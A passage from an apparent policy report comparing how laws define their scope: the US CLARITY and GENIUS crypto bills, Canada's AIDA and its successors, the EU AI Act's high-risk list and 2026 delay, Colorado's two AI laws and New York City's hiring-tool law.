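The House passed the CLARITY Act on 17 July 2025 by 294 votes to 134, with 78 Democrats in favour, according to the price-tracking site Coin360 (2026). The Senate Banking Committee approved its own version in May 2026 by 15 votes to 9 (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, *Senate Banking Advances Market Structure, Senate Confirms Warsh as Fed Chair*, 2026). Senate Republicans merged this with a bill from the Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC. On 15 September 2026 the motion to take up the merged bill, which needed 60 votes, failed by 49 to 50, with all the Democrats and four Republicans against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Even with those four Republicans, the motion would have been seven votes short, so the Democrats' reasons for opposing it matter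 most.

The evidence points first to a dispute over ethics rules. President Trump's family has made a great deal of money from cryptocurrency ventures, and Democrats wanted the bill to restrain officials who regulate the industry while profiting from it. The July text prohibited officials and their spouses from issuing or sponsoring tokens for payment. But only the US attorney general, whom the president appoints, could enforce the ban, and it would expire on 20 January 2029, the day the president's term ends. Letting state attorneys general enforce it appeared to be the most disputed idea in the talks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). Some Republicans were also concerned about ethics. In July the bitcoin investment firm NYDIG assumed that Senator Thom Tillis would withhold support unless the ethics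 language became stronger.

The dispute over stablecoin yield explains the bill's delay better than its defeat. Stablecoins are tokens that issuers promise to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and banks feared that customers would move their deposits into them if exchanges paid rewards on them. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the chief executive of Coinbase, the largest American exchange, withdrew support for the Senate draft over the issue, and the Banking Committee postponed its vote. The committee's May text prohibited certain companies from paying "any form of interest or yield" on stablecoins in some circumstances. According to NYDIG, a compromise had largely settled the matter by July, though the banks still disliked it. The law firm Steptoe lists the rewards among the main causes of the delay, along with ethics and the effort to include the Agriculture Committee's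 provisions.

It is harder to tell whether the dispute over the CFTC's role was about definitions. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes the decision to give that agency most of the control as controversial, because critics thought the industry was choosing the weaker regulator. The definition of a digital commodity puts a token under the CFTC, so the objection fits the view that definitions stand in for fights over jurisdiction. But a more exact definition would not have given the critics the stronger regulator they wanted.

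The test for tokens seems to have contributed little to the outcome. The Senate's ancillary-asset structure did not change between the committee's text and the July version. The Republicans' final offer, made two days before the vote, changed the ethics rules, the stablecoin provisions and the protections for software developers, according to Ng (2026), in *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text*. The definition of an ancillary asset was not among the main changes.

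The definition behind the bill's developer protections did hurt its chances. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, one part of the package, would declare that developers who never control users' money are not "money transmitters", businesses that must register and check for money laundering. Prosecutors had used that term against programmers. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, who helped create Tornado Cash, a program that hides where tokens come from, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Developers saw this as punishment for writing code, while some legislators feared that the exemption would shelter money launderers. The dispute was still unresolved in July. Democrats had also criticised the bill's treatment of DeFi in January, though Senator Cory Booker, who led their negotiators, blamed the White House, which he said had "made this infinitely harder".

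In October the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, a sponsor of the bill, described the result as a rejection of safeguards for customers' funds. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) pointed out that the Senate had never voted on those safeguards separately. The disagreement over ethics rules was probably enough to defeat the bill, even without a dispute over definitions. With stronger ethics rules, the bill might still have stalled over the next obstacle for Democrats, the definition of a money transmitter.

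### One narrow object: the payment stablecoin

The GENIUS Act passed the House on the same day in July 2025 as the CLARITY Act and became law the next day. It regulates only the "payment stablecoin", a token meant for payments whose issuer must redeem it for a fixed amount of money and leads people to expect that its value will stay stable. The definition excludes national currencies, bank deposits and securities. Issuers must back each token with cash or similarly safe assets.

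This definition avoided most of the questions that complicated the broader bill. No one has to judge whether a stablecoin network is mature, because the test is whether the issuer has promised to redeem the coin. The legal duties always fall on that issuer. The act also provides that a payment stablecoin from an approved issuer is neither a security nor a commodity, and it gives primary oversight to banking regulators. These provisions removed the contest between the SEC and the CFTC from the bill.

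The first attempt to bring the stablecoin bill to the Senate floor failed by 48 votes to 49, after Democrats decided that the sponsor's revisions did not go far enough, according to Roll Call's *Senate stablecoin bill trips on cloture vote* (2025). The sponsors made further changes, and in June 2025 the Senate passed the bill by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour. Those Democrats had the same ethical complaint then, because the Trump family's company had launched its own stablecoin that spring. The final act did not stop it.

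This is the best evidence that the narrow definition helped, since a similar objection stopped the broad bill but only delayed the narrow one. The evidence is far from conclusive, though. The CLARITY Act vote came seven weeks before the midterm elections, after the family had spent another year in the cryptocurrency business, and a Democrat who had set the objection aside once might not have been willing to do so again. The narrow bill was also easier to pass because few people opposed making issuers hold reserves.

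The GENIUS Act's narrow wording also caused a dispute. The act forbids stablecoin issuers to pay interest to holders, but its ban does not mention exchanges that pay rewards on other companies' stablecoins. Banks regarded this as a loophole and asked the Senate to close it in the CLARITY Act, and the dispute delayed that bill.

### The agencies act without Congress

The SEC has meanwhile done by interpretation much of what the CLARITY Act would have done by statute. The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (March 2026) sorts tokens into digital commodities, digital collectibles, digital tools, stablecoins and digital securities. Tokens in the first three groups are not securities in themselves. A company can still sell one as part of an investment contract, in which case the contract is the security, as in *Howey*, where the security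 was the deal rather than the oranges.

Under this interpretation, a digital commodity takes its value from a working network and from supply and demand, rather than from other people's managerial efforts. The document names 16 examples and mentions others in a footnote. The 16 include Solana and Cardano, which the SEC had called securities when it sued Coinbase in 2023. Congress had not changed the definition of a security since that lawsuit. The footnote lists LBRY Credits, although the SEC had won a case in 2022 against the company that sold them. Both positions can hold under the interpretation because the court had ruled on how the company offered the tokens.

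A functional network must have no "central party" with operational, economic or voting control, but the interpretation does not set a 20% limit or any other threshold for how large a holding counts as control. Stow Labs, with 22% at launch, would need legal advice on whether it had control.

In August the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Proposes New Rules for Investment Contracts Involving Crypto Assets* (2026). Without full registration, a start-up could raise $5 million over four years and a larger company could raise up to $75 million a year, which is also the annual cap in the House bill. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026) explains that an issuer could also end the investment contract by certifying that it had finished, or permanently stopped, the managerial work it had promised. This provision resembles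 the Senate's ancillary-asset test, and the SEC could still challenge a certificate, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). In early November SEC staff treated another token, Canton Coin, as a digital commodity in a letter to its backers, according to Daodu's *The SEC Just Called Canton Coin a Digital Commodity, Not a Security* (2026).

The CFTC has undertaken to apply its own statute consistently with the interpretation, but the agencies acknowledged that the document does not change either one's legal powers. The CFTC therefore still cannot make spot exchanges register, and each token the SEC releases from its jurisdiction moves into a market that no federal agency fully supervises. Later commissioners could also withdraw the interpretation as easily as the current ones replaced the SEC staff's 2019 guidance. Only Congress can fix these two problems. The CLARITY Act was still pending in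 the Senate on 22 October, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

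## Leaving the definition to later regulations: Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022. Most of its duties applied to "high-impact" AI systems. The government planned for Parliament to pass the law first and for the cabinet to decide later, by regulation, which systems were high-impact.

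AIDA was one of three acts in a single bill, C-27. The other two would have replaced the federal privacy law for businesses and created a tribunal for privacy cases. The government had proposed both in an earlier bill, which lapsed before the 2021 election, but AIDA was new. The law professor Scassa (2023) writes in *Regulating AI in Canada* that the government had not consulted the public on it.

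### What a company could and could not work out

AIDA defined an AI system as a technological system that works at least partly on its own and processes "data related to human activities" to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. The definition named genetic algorithms, neural networks and machine learning, then added "or another technique", so it excluded almost no methods. A spreadsheet formula that predicts a shop's sales could arguably have counted. But because the data had to relate to human activities, the definition would probably have excluded a controller that opens a dam's gates according to rainfall and river levels, even though a mistake could drown people.

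Suppose a company in Halifax sells software that ranks job applicants for employers across Canada. The software would have counted as an AI system under AIDA because it uses machine learning to make recommendations from data about people's careers. Its sale across provincial borders falls under the federal government's power over trade. AIDA would have required the company to assess whether the software was a high-impact system. If it was, the company would have had to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether its measures worked, publish a description of the software, and notify the minister of any likely material harm. The company could have been fined up to $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, for breaking these rules.

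The company could not have done the assessment in 2022, because AIDA defined a high-impact system as an AI system that met the criteria in the regulations, and no regulations existed.

### Why the government left the term open

The industry department explained its reasons in a companion document in March 2023. *Planned Obsolescence* (Liauw and Krishnamurthy, 2023), a report from the University of Ottawa's technology law clinic CIPPIC, recounts that the department wanted to identify the systems precisely, align with foreign laws such as the EU's AI Act, and update the criteria as the technology advanced. The document listed factors that the cabinet might consider, such as the severity of possible harm and whether people could opt out. The department expected the regulations to take at least two years after the bill passed.

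There was a good argument for leaving the definition to regulations. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after Champagne introduced AIDA, and a list of dangerous uses written that June would probably not have mentioned general chatbots. The cabinet could have added chatbots by regulation, without going back to Parliament. The EU was also still negotiating its own law, so any Canadian list might soon have differed from the list in a much larger market.

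But the power to add a system to a law helps only if the law's duties suit that system. AIDA's duties were written for systems with a known purpose, such as ranking applicants. When the government decided in 2023 to cover general chatbots, it proposed new duties for them, which required amending the bill.

### The objections

Scassa called the bill "almost a regulatory blank cheque". Besides the meaning of "high-impact", the cabinet would have decided how companies should assess their systems and reduce risks, what counted as material harm, and most of the administrative penalty scheme. AIDA also overlapped with laws on human rights, privacy and health products. Scassa observed that the bill's scope was hard to assess fully without the definition, so it was hard to tell how much it would duplicate those laws.

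Scassa also warned that the regulations might never come. Canada's anti-spam law of 2010 included a right for individuals to sue, which had still not taken effect more than twelve years later. This risk was especially serious for AIDA because most of the act would have applied to nobody without a regulation defining its central term.

The preamble to C-27 promised an "agile" framework. Scassa disputed the government's idea of agility, arguing that an agile regulator experiments and learns, for example by letting companies test new products under supervision. AIDA moved rules from a statute into regulations but created no independent regulator, and it gave oversight to the minister whose department promotes the AI industry.

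Barry Sookman, a Toronto technology lawyer, objected that AIDA did not even contain criteria that the cabinet had to apply when it defined "high-impact." Congress, by contrast, had given the FCC a test for extending CALEA to new services.

Liauw and Krishnamurthy doubted that even the broad definition of an AI system could keep up with the technology. They objected much more strongly to the lack of a definition for "high-impact system", which they called "unacceptable" in a bill aimed mainly at such systems. They proposed covering systems with "a high or substantial impact on the rights of Canadians" and putting the factors from the companion document into the act itself. The second suggestion was more useful, because under the first the Halifax company would still have had to guess whether its software's impact was "substantial". They also compared AIDA, which defined nine terms, with the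 EU's draft, which defined 44, but this is weaker evidence, since a law can define many terms and still be unclear about its scope.

The missing definition also made AIDA hard to debate. People usually test a definition against particular cases, as critics of the intrusion-software rule did. Nobody could do this with AIDA, because for almost any system, the cabinet would decide later whether it was covered.

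### The list of November 2023

Champagne promised the House of Commons industry committee changes in September 2023 and sent it the text on 28 November. The covering letter acknowledged that the most consistent request, from both stakeholders and parliamentarians, had been for more clarity. The guide to the amendments from ISED, as the industry department is known, explains the new structure. An AI system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably be placed in a class on a list attached to the act:

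1. decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal;
2. decisions about whether to provide a service to a person, what kind, at what cost and in what order;
3. the use of biometric data to identify people, other than to confirm someone's identity with their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
4. the moderation or ranking of content on online platforms;
5. health care and emergency services, except for medical devices that already have their own rules;
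6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about a person in a case before them;
7. help for police officers in their duties.

This definition was based on use, like the EU's list of high-risk uses. The cabinet could add, change or delete a class by regulation, but would first have to consider the risk of adverse effects on people and society, how severe and widespread those effects were, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already regulated the use adequately.

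The amendments also redefined an AI system as one that uses a model to make inferences and so generates output. This was close to the definition that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had just adopted. The new definition dropped the list of techniques and the limit to data on human activities.

General-purpose systems, meaning those designed for many fields and purposes, including ones their developers had not thought of, got separate duties. Before releasing one, a company would have to assess the potential harm from any reasonably foreseeable use, test the system's safeguards, get a third party to check its compliance, and make its "best efforts" to ensure the public could recognise AI-generated text, images, audio and video. These duties partly solved the problem of regulating systems with no single intended use. A system that the company also intended for a listed use would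 have to meet the high-impact duties as well.

| System | Bill as introduced in 2022 | With the 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | AI system, but perhaps not high-impact | High-impact |
| App that decides which pizza order goes out first | AI system, but perhaps not high-impact | High-impact, on a literal reading of class 2 |
| Controller that opens a dam's gates | Probably not an AI system | AI system, but not in any class |
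| General chatbot | AI system, but perhaps not high-impact | General-purpose, with its own duties |

The list covered the pizza app but not the dam, so it was both too broad and too narrow. ISED responded to the concern about breadth by saying that duties would grow with risk, so a low-risk use in a listed class would need little mitigation. The pizza company would still have had to carry out an assessment, write a manual and keep records. The list left out critical infrastructure, which the EU's list includes, but the cabinet could have added it.

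### Which objections the amendments met

The amendments met the objection about scope fairly well. The Halifax company could now find its product on the list. The four factors supplied the criteria Sookman had said were missing, although the cabinet only had to take them into account and could still have removed a class. The proposed AI and Data Commissioner could also have ordered a company to submit its assessment of whether its system was covered, and would have had to tell the company whether the Commissioner agreed and why.

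They did much less to define what the duties required. The clause on releasing a general-purpose system listed nine requirements, and eight of them depended at least partly on regulations that did not exist. The ninth was to test the safeguards that one of those eight required. A company would therefore have known that the law covered it, but not exactly what it had to do.

The amendments also did not make the regulator independent. They gave the Commissioner investigative powers that the original bill had given the minister, but the Commissioner would still have worked inside ISED, and the minister would have kept the power to order companies to stop using a system. Liauw and Krishnamurthy had also wanted AIDA to cover the federal government's own use of AI, but the amended bill still did not. The government replied that its institutions already followed an internal directive on automated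 decisions, and that AIDA would apply to companies that sold systems to public bodies.

### The committee and the end of the bill

The House of Commons had approved C-27 in principle in April 2023, with a separate vote on AIDA. The industry committee began its hearings in September. Champagne announced the changes on the first day but did not supply the text, so the committee passed a motion two days later to obtain the drafts. It agreed that the AIDA amendments could wait until it reached that part of the bill.

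In early 2024 Amazon and Microsoft complained to the committee that the bill still did not distinguish well enough between high-risk and low-risk systems. Dozens of civil-society groups wanted the government to withdraw AIDA and start again with a public consultation, as Scassa had recommended. The government replied that it had held more than 300 meetings about the bill, but critics pointed out that most were with businesses and that they took place after the government had introduced the bill.

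That spring the committee started voting on the bill clause by clause. The privacy act came first, and by the autumn the members were stuck on the proposed privacy tribunal. They never reached AIDA, so they did not vote on the new list or on the original definition.

From late September 2024, debate on a Conservative motion about documents from a federal green-technology fund also took up nearly all the House's time for government bills. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister, and Parliament was prorogued the same day, which ended C-27. MPs could have voted to revive the bill in a new session, but Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election before one began.

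### Did the empty definition stop AIDA?

The definition mattered by the first check. The minister rewrote it because stakeholders and members of Parliament asked for clarity, and the new text addressed their complaint. But the committee never adopted the rewrite, so it shows only that the government thought it had to change the scope to get the bill passed.

The second check gives the opposite result, because nobody with the power to decide rejected AIDA over its definition. The committee was arguing about a privacy tribunal when its work stopped, and Trudeau prorogued Parliament because of a crisis in the governing party. On the third check, prorogation would have ended the bill whatever it contained. The deadlock in the House would probably have held up even a finished bill that autumn.

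There is no evidence on the fourth check, because no later Canadian government has introduced AIDA with a better definition.

The undefined term partly explains why C-27 was still in committee after more than 30 months. The government took 17 months to publish a list that it could have drafted before introducing the bill, and the committee had to study a proposal that was changing during the hearings. Public consultation beforehand would probably have produced the list sooner, so the thin consultation and the missing definition were largely the same mistake. That mistake also turned people who wanted AI regulation, including Scassa, against the bill.

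Combining AIDA with privacy reform probably did more to end the bill than leaving the definition to later regulations. The committee had to finish two other acts before it could vote on AIDA, and it got stuck on them. The missing definition seems to have contributed to the delay and the 2023 rewrite, but only slightly to the bill's end. It would have mattered more if the committee had reached AIDA, because the disputes over the scope of the seven classes were still unresolved.

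### What Canada has proposed since

Carney's government appointed Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, in May 2025. Solomon soon said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. In June 2026 the government published an AI strategy and introduced one bill on online safety and another on privacy, as Karadeglija reported in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026). Neither bill tries again to regulate AI in general.

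The privacy bill, C-36, contains nothing like AIDA, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. It keeps C-27's duty to disclose the use of automated decision systems (DLA Piper, 2026). Privacy reform no longer has to wait for Parliament to agree on AI, and WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada’s Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* (2026) calls the change in structure significant.

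The online safety bill covers one kind of AI product. Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a "chatbot service" is an AI system that meets five conditions:

- it communicates over the internet;
- people in Canada can reach it through a public website or app;
- it converses in natural language and gives adaptive, human-like responses;
- a user could have a simulated long-term relationship with it, such as a friendship or therapy;
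- its developer or operator has not fully determined its responses in advance.

Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) points out that the bill does not define "artificial intelligence system". The omission probably matters little, because the other conditions largely determine what is covered. The fourth condition depends on what a system can do, so a general chatbot that most people use for office work is covered if it can also act as a friend.

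In Bill C-34, the government has again left part of the scope to the cabinet. A chatbot service is regulated only if it has a "significant number of users", a threshold the cabinet will set, or if the cabinet designates it because it poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. The cabinet can also exempt systems that serve only certain purposes. Lawyers have repeated the old complaint, more mildly. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls the scope of the duties largely unknown, and McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* also warns of uncertainty. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs an AI safety group, told The Canadian Press in *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) that the bill's effectiveness depends on how the government works out the details.

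Still, this gap is smaller than the one in AIDA. A company with a companion app can tell that its product is a chatbot service and needs to learn only whether it has enough users. The Halifax company can tell that the bill doesn't cover its software, which does not converse with anyone. Members of Parliament can also debate particular cases, because the bill itself describes the product. The blogger arcanistzed has already raised the case of talking toys in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. A plush toy that connects to the internet without a website or an app might not meet the second condition, even though children may become as attached to it as to a chatbot on a phone.

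By late July 2026, the House had not begun to debate C-34 (Parliament of Canada, *C-34, 45th Parliament, 1st session*, 2026) or C-36 (Parliament of Canada, *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session*, 2026).

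## Defining AI by its use: the European Union's high-risk list and Colorado's two laws

The classes that Canada's government tried to add to AIDA in 2023 were a list of uses. A list alone covers too much, because almost any software can play some part in a sensitive decision, such as the word processor in which a judge types a ruling or the search box a hiring manager uses to find applications. Legislators who define AI by its use therefore usually also specify how much the system must affect the decision.

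That test is hard to set. If any contribution from software counts, the law covers word processors. If only full automation counts, an employer can avoid the law by having someone click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. The European Union, New York City and Colorado, in both of its laws, chose tests between these extremes.

### From a list of techniques to the word "infers"

The EU's AI Act needed a definition of AI before it could list uses. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered software developed with any of the techniques in an annex. These fell into three groups: machine learning; logic-based approaches such as expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written; and statistical approaches, search and optimisation. The third group would have covered a good deal of ordinary software, perhaps even a route planner that looks for the shortest path. The Commission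 could have updated the annex without a new law, so the list would have been easier to keep current than the exemptions in the GMO directive.

Member states thought the list too broad. In December 2022 the Council dropped the third group and required some autonomy. In June 2023 Parliament voted for a definition without a list, close to the one used by the OECD. The OECD revised its wording that November, and the final act of 2024 is nearly identical to the revised text. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers" from its input how to produce a result, which may be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content.

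This wording names no technique, so a new method cannot make it obsolete the way gene editing did with the GMO directive. But the definition now relies almost entirely on the word "infers" to separate AI from other software. A recital excludes systems that follow rules defined only by people, and Commission guidelines of February 2025 exclude standard spreadsheets without AI features. The guidelines also exclude some long-established statistical methods, although banks use similar methods to score borrowers, and credit scoring is on the act's high-risk list.

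The rewrite probably mattered less than the effort spent on it suggests, because most of the act's duties depend on what a system is for. Schuett had made the same observation about the 2021 proposal.

### The high-risk list and its exception

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under the EU laws in Annex I. Or its provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, can intend it for a use in Annex III. That annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Within employment, for example, it names software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks,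 check their training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. (General-purpose models have separate rules, based mainly on capability.)

The 2021 proposal had no test of influence, so every system intended for a listed use was high-risk. The Council wanted to release systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted to cover only systems that posed a significant risk, and to make a provider who claimed otherwise notify a regulator, which would have had three months to object. The negotiators combined the two ideas in Article 6(3). A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, it must be intended for at least one of these jobs:

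- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents;
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- finding patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's earlier assessment unless somebody properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by translating files.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exception. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to assess, for example, a person's performance at work. Software that deletes duplicate job applications could qualify, but software that ranks applicants is profiling them, so it remains high-risk however little weight the employer gives the ranking. For hiring tools, the EU has therefore mostly avoided the question of how much a system influences the decision.

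Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies, but they must register the system in an EU database and write down their reasoning before they sell it.

### The 2026 delay

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out a "Digital Omnibus on AI" that would have tied the start date to the readiness of technical standards, with final deadlines. Negotiators had hoped to finish in April 2026 but disagreed over Annex I, which lists product laws, according to Mondaq (2026). The final text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

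Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules now apply from fixed dates, 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. The reasons given in the recitals are late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, not the definition of AI or the list of uses. The regulation did not amend the definition, the list or the Article 6(3) exception.

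The definition of "safety component" did change. Under the old wording, providers could not easily tell whether their software qualified, and according to the recitals, the term risked covering too much. Under the new text, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that closes a gas boiler's valve when it detects a leak would therefore be a safety component. Software that learns a household's routine so that the boiler burns less fuel normally would not, but it counts regardless of its purpose if a fault in it could endanger somebody.

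The regulation also moved industrial machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028, so the move affects which law a manufacturer follows more than whether it has duties.

The delay also narrowed the scope, because a system already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Selling a single unit before then exempts every other unit of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to private employers after the rules begin. Under the original dates, that tool would have been covered from its first sale.

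The omnibus bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A definition based only on intended use would have missed general-purpose image generators that anybody can misuse, so the ban also applies to sellers of systems that lack reasonable safeguards and for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

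Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Because this objection is to the duties, a shorter list would answer it only for the companies removed. Companies also still lack final guidance on applying the list. The act required the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6 by February 2026, but according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), they were still a draft when the omnibus was published.

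### Colorado's first law: a "substantial factor"

The definition of an AI system in Colorado's AI law resembles those of the EU and the OECD, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's briefing *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, the employment-law blog Workforce Bulletin reported.

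The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a "high-risk" system as one that made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether people got a job, a loan, a home, insurance, health care, education, legal services or an essential government service, or on what terms. A substantial factor was anything an AI system generated that helped in making the decision and was "capable of altering" its outcome.

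An earlier committee amendment had stopped at roughly that point, according to the text on the Colorado General Assembly's website. The final law extended the term to any use of AI to generate content about a person that somebody then used as a basis for the decision. This was a low threshold, since almost any recommendation a manager reads could alter what they do.

The law also listed technologies that were not high-risk, among them calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets, "unless" they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. A system that did neither was already outside the high-risk definition, so the exclusion had no legal effect, though it may have reassured small businesses that they could go on using spreadsheets.

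Other states were considering similar laws. Connecticut's version failed after its governor threatened a veto, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

### Two years of revision

In December 2024 the software trade group BSA (2024) sent Colorado proposed edits to its law that would have based the definition of "high-risk" on a system's intended purpose. This change would have spared developers whose customers put a general tool to an unexpected use. In spring 2025 the law's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, introduced a bill with narrower definitions, but it died within days. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill lists an exception for some developers who release their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and a new definition of "algorithmic discrimination" limited to violations of existing anti-discrimination law.

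Legislators tried again in a special session that August. Talks broke down over how developers and the businesses that use their systems should share liability, so the legislature only postponed the law to 30 June 2026.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order criticising the Colorado law on the grounds that its rules on discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court to block the law, arguing that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The 2024 law never took effect, because the legislature replaced it before the court could settle the question. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

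The lawsuit probably did not produce the new definitions. The framework that the governor's Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) first released in March already defined the covered technology in the same words as the replacement law.

### The second law: "materially influence"

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" rather than "artificial intelligence." It defines the term as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps somebody decide something about an individual. This part of the definition is broader than the one in Colorado's earlier law because the technology doesn't have to infer anything, so a program that follows hand-written rules can qualify.

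The act then narrows its scope to technology that people use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The 2024 law required only that the output could alter the outcome.

Suppose a Denver hotel has 200 applicants for a receptionist's job, and the manager wants to interview 20. The table shows how both laws treat two tools, hiring software trained on the hotel's past choices and a spreadsheet.

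| How the manager uses the tool | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| The software ranks the applicants, and she interviews the top 20 | High-risk | Covered |
| She picks 20 herself, then checks the software's ranking and changes nothing | Probably high-risk, since the ranking could have changed her mind | Probably not covered, since it affected nothing |
| The spreadsheet adds up points by a formula she wrote, and she reads the sorted list | Probably not an AI system | Excluded |
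| The spreadsheet sends each application to a language model for a score, and she interviews the top 20 | High-risk | Covered |
| Her own formula automatically rejects everyone below 60 points | Probably not an AI system | Probably covered |

The 2026 law excludes spreadsheets only if they "require human analysis" and use neither machine learning nor large language models. No "unless" clause cancels this exclusion, so it has some effect. The hotel manager can tell from her own spreadsheet whether it applies. As the last row of the table shows, the new law is also broader in one respect, because it can cover a simple formula that rejects people without human review.

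The second row would be difficult to enforce, because only the manager could know whether the ranking changed her mind, and even she may not be sure.

The 2026 law also covers fewer areas. It dropped legal services, limited housing to the lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado, and excluded advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention. General chatbots are outside the law if nobody markets or sets them up for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. Developers must give a business documents only if they marketed, configured or licensed the product for such decisions, which gives BSA much of what it wanted.

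### What the repeal removed

The definitions in Colorado's later law leave out some borderline cases, but both laws cover ordinary hiring tools, the kind of system the 2024 law was mainly written for. The later law reduced the duties far more than it narrowed the definitions.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the system | Developers and businesses using it | Removed |
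| Run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact every year | Businesses using it, except some with fewer than 50 employees | Removed |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and businesses using it | Removed |
| Give customers documentation | Developers | Kept, with less detail |
| Tell people before the decision | Businesses using it | Kept, and a prominent public notice is enough |
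| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Businesses using it, with the main reasons | Kept, with a description of the system's role within 30 days |
| Let the person ask for human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The law firm Baker Botts (2026) called the new obligations narrower and more precisely scoped. Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the 2026 act tells courts to divide liability between developer and user according to fault. But the hotel no longer has a duty to check, before somebody complains, whether its software marks down older applicants.

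By the checks used in this report, the definition had a secondary role in the repeal. Legislators rewrote it, which satisfies the first check. On the second, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general promised in a joint letter of June 2024 to limit the definition to the most high-risk systems, but they also promised to ease several duties, and the 2025 talks failed over liability. The replacement passed easily, but it changed both the definition and the duties, so it is unclear which change mattered. The federal government criticized a different definition, that of "algorithmic discrimination", which describes the harm rather than the technology. The 2026 act drops that term.

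Colorado kept a similar scope but made the duties much lighter. If the main dispute had been over which systems to cover, the natural compromise would have been to narrow the definition and keep the old duties.

### New York City: the wording in practice

Neither the EU's nor Colorado's rules for hiring tools have applied to anyone yet, but New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023. It bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

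The law covers a tool that issues a score, classification or recommendation and that employers use "to substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under rules the city's consumer protection department later issued, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The Denver hotel's software would be covered in New York if the manager simply interviewed the top 20 applicants, but not if she gave equal weight to the ranking and her own reading of each application. Her spreadsheet would not be covered either, because the rules include only techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights.

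For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check, as job applicants would, whether 391 employers had each posted an audit and a notice. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

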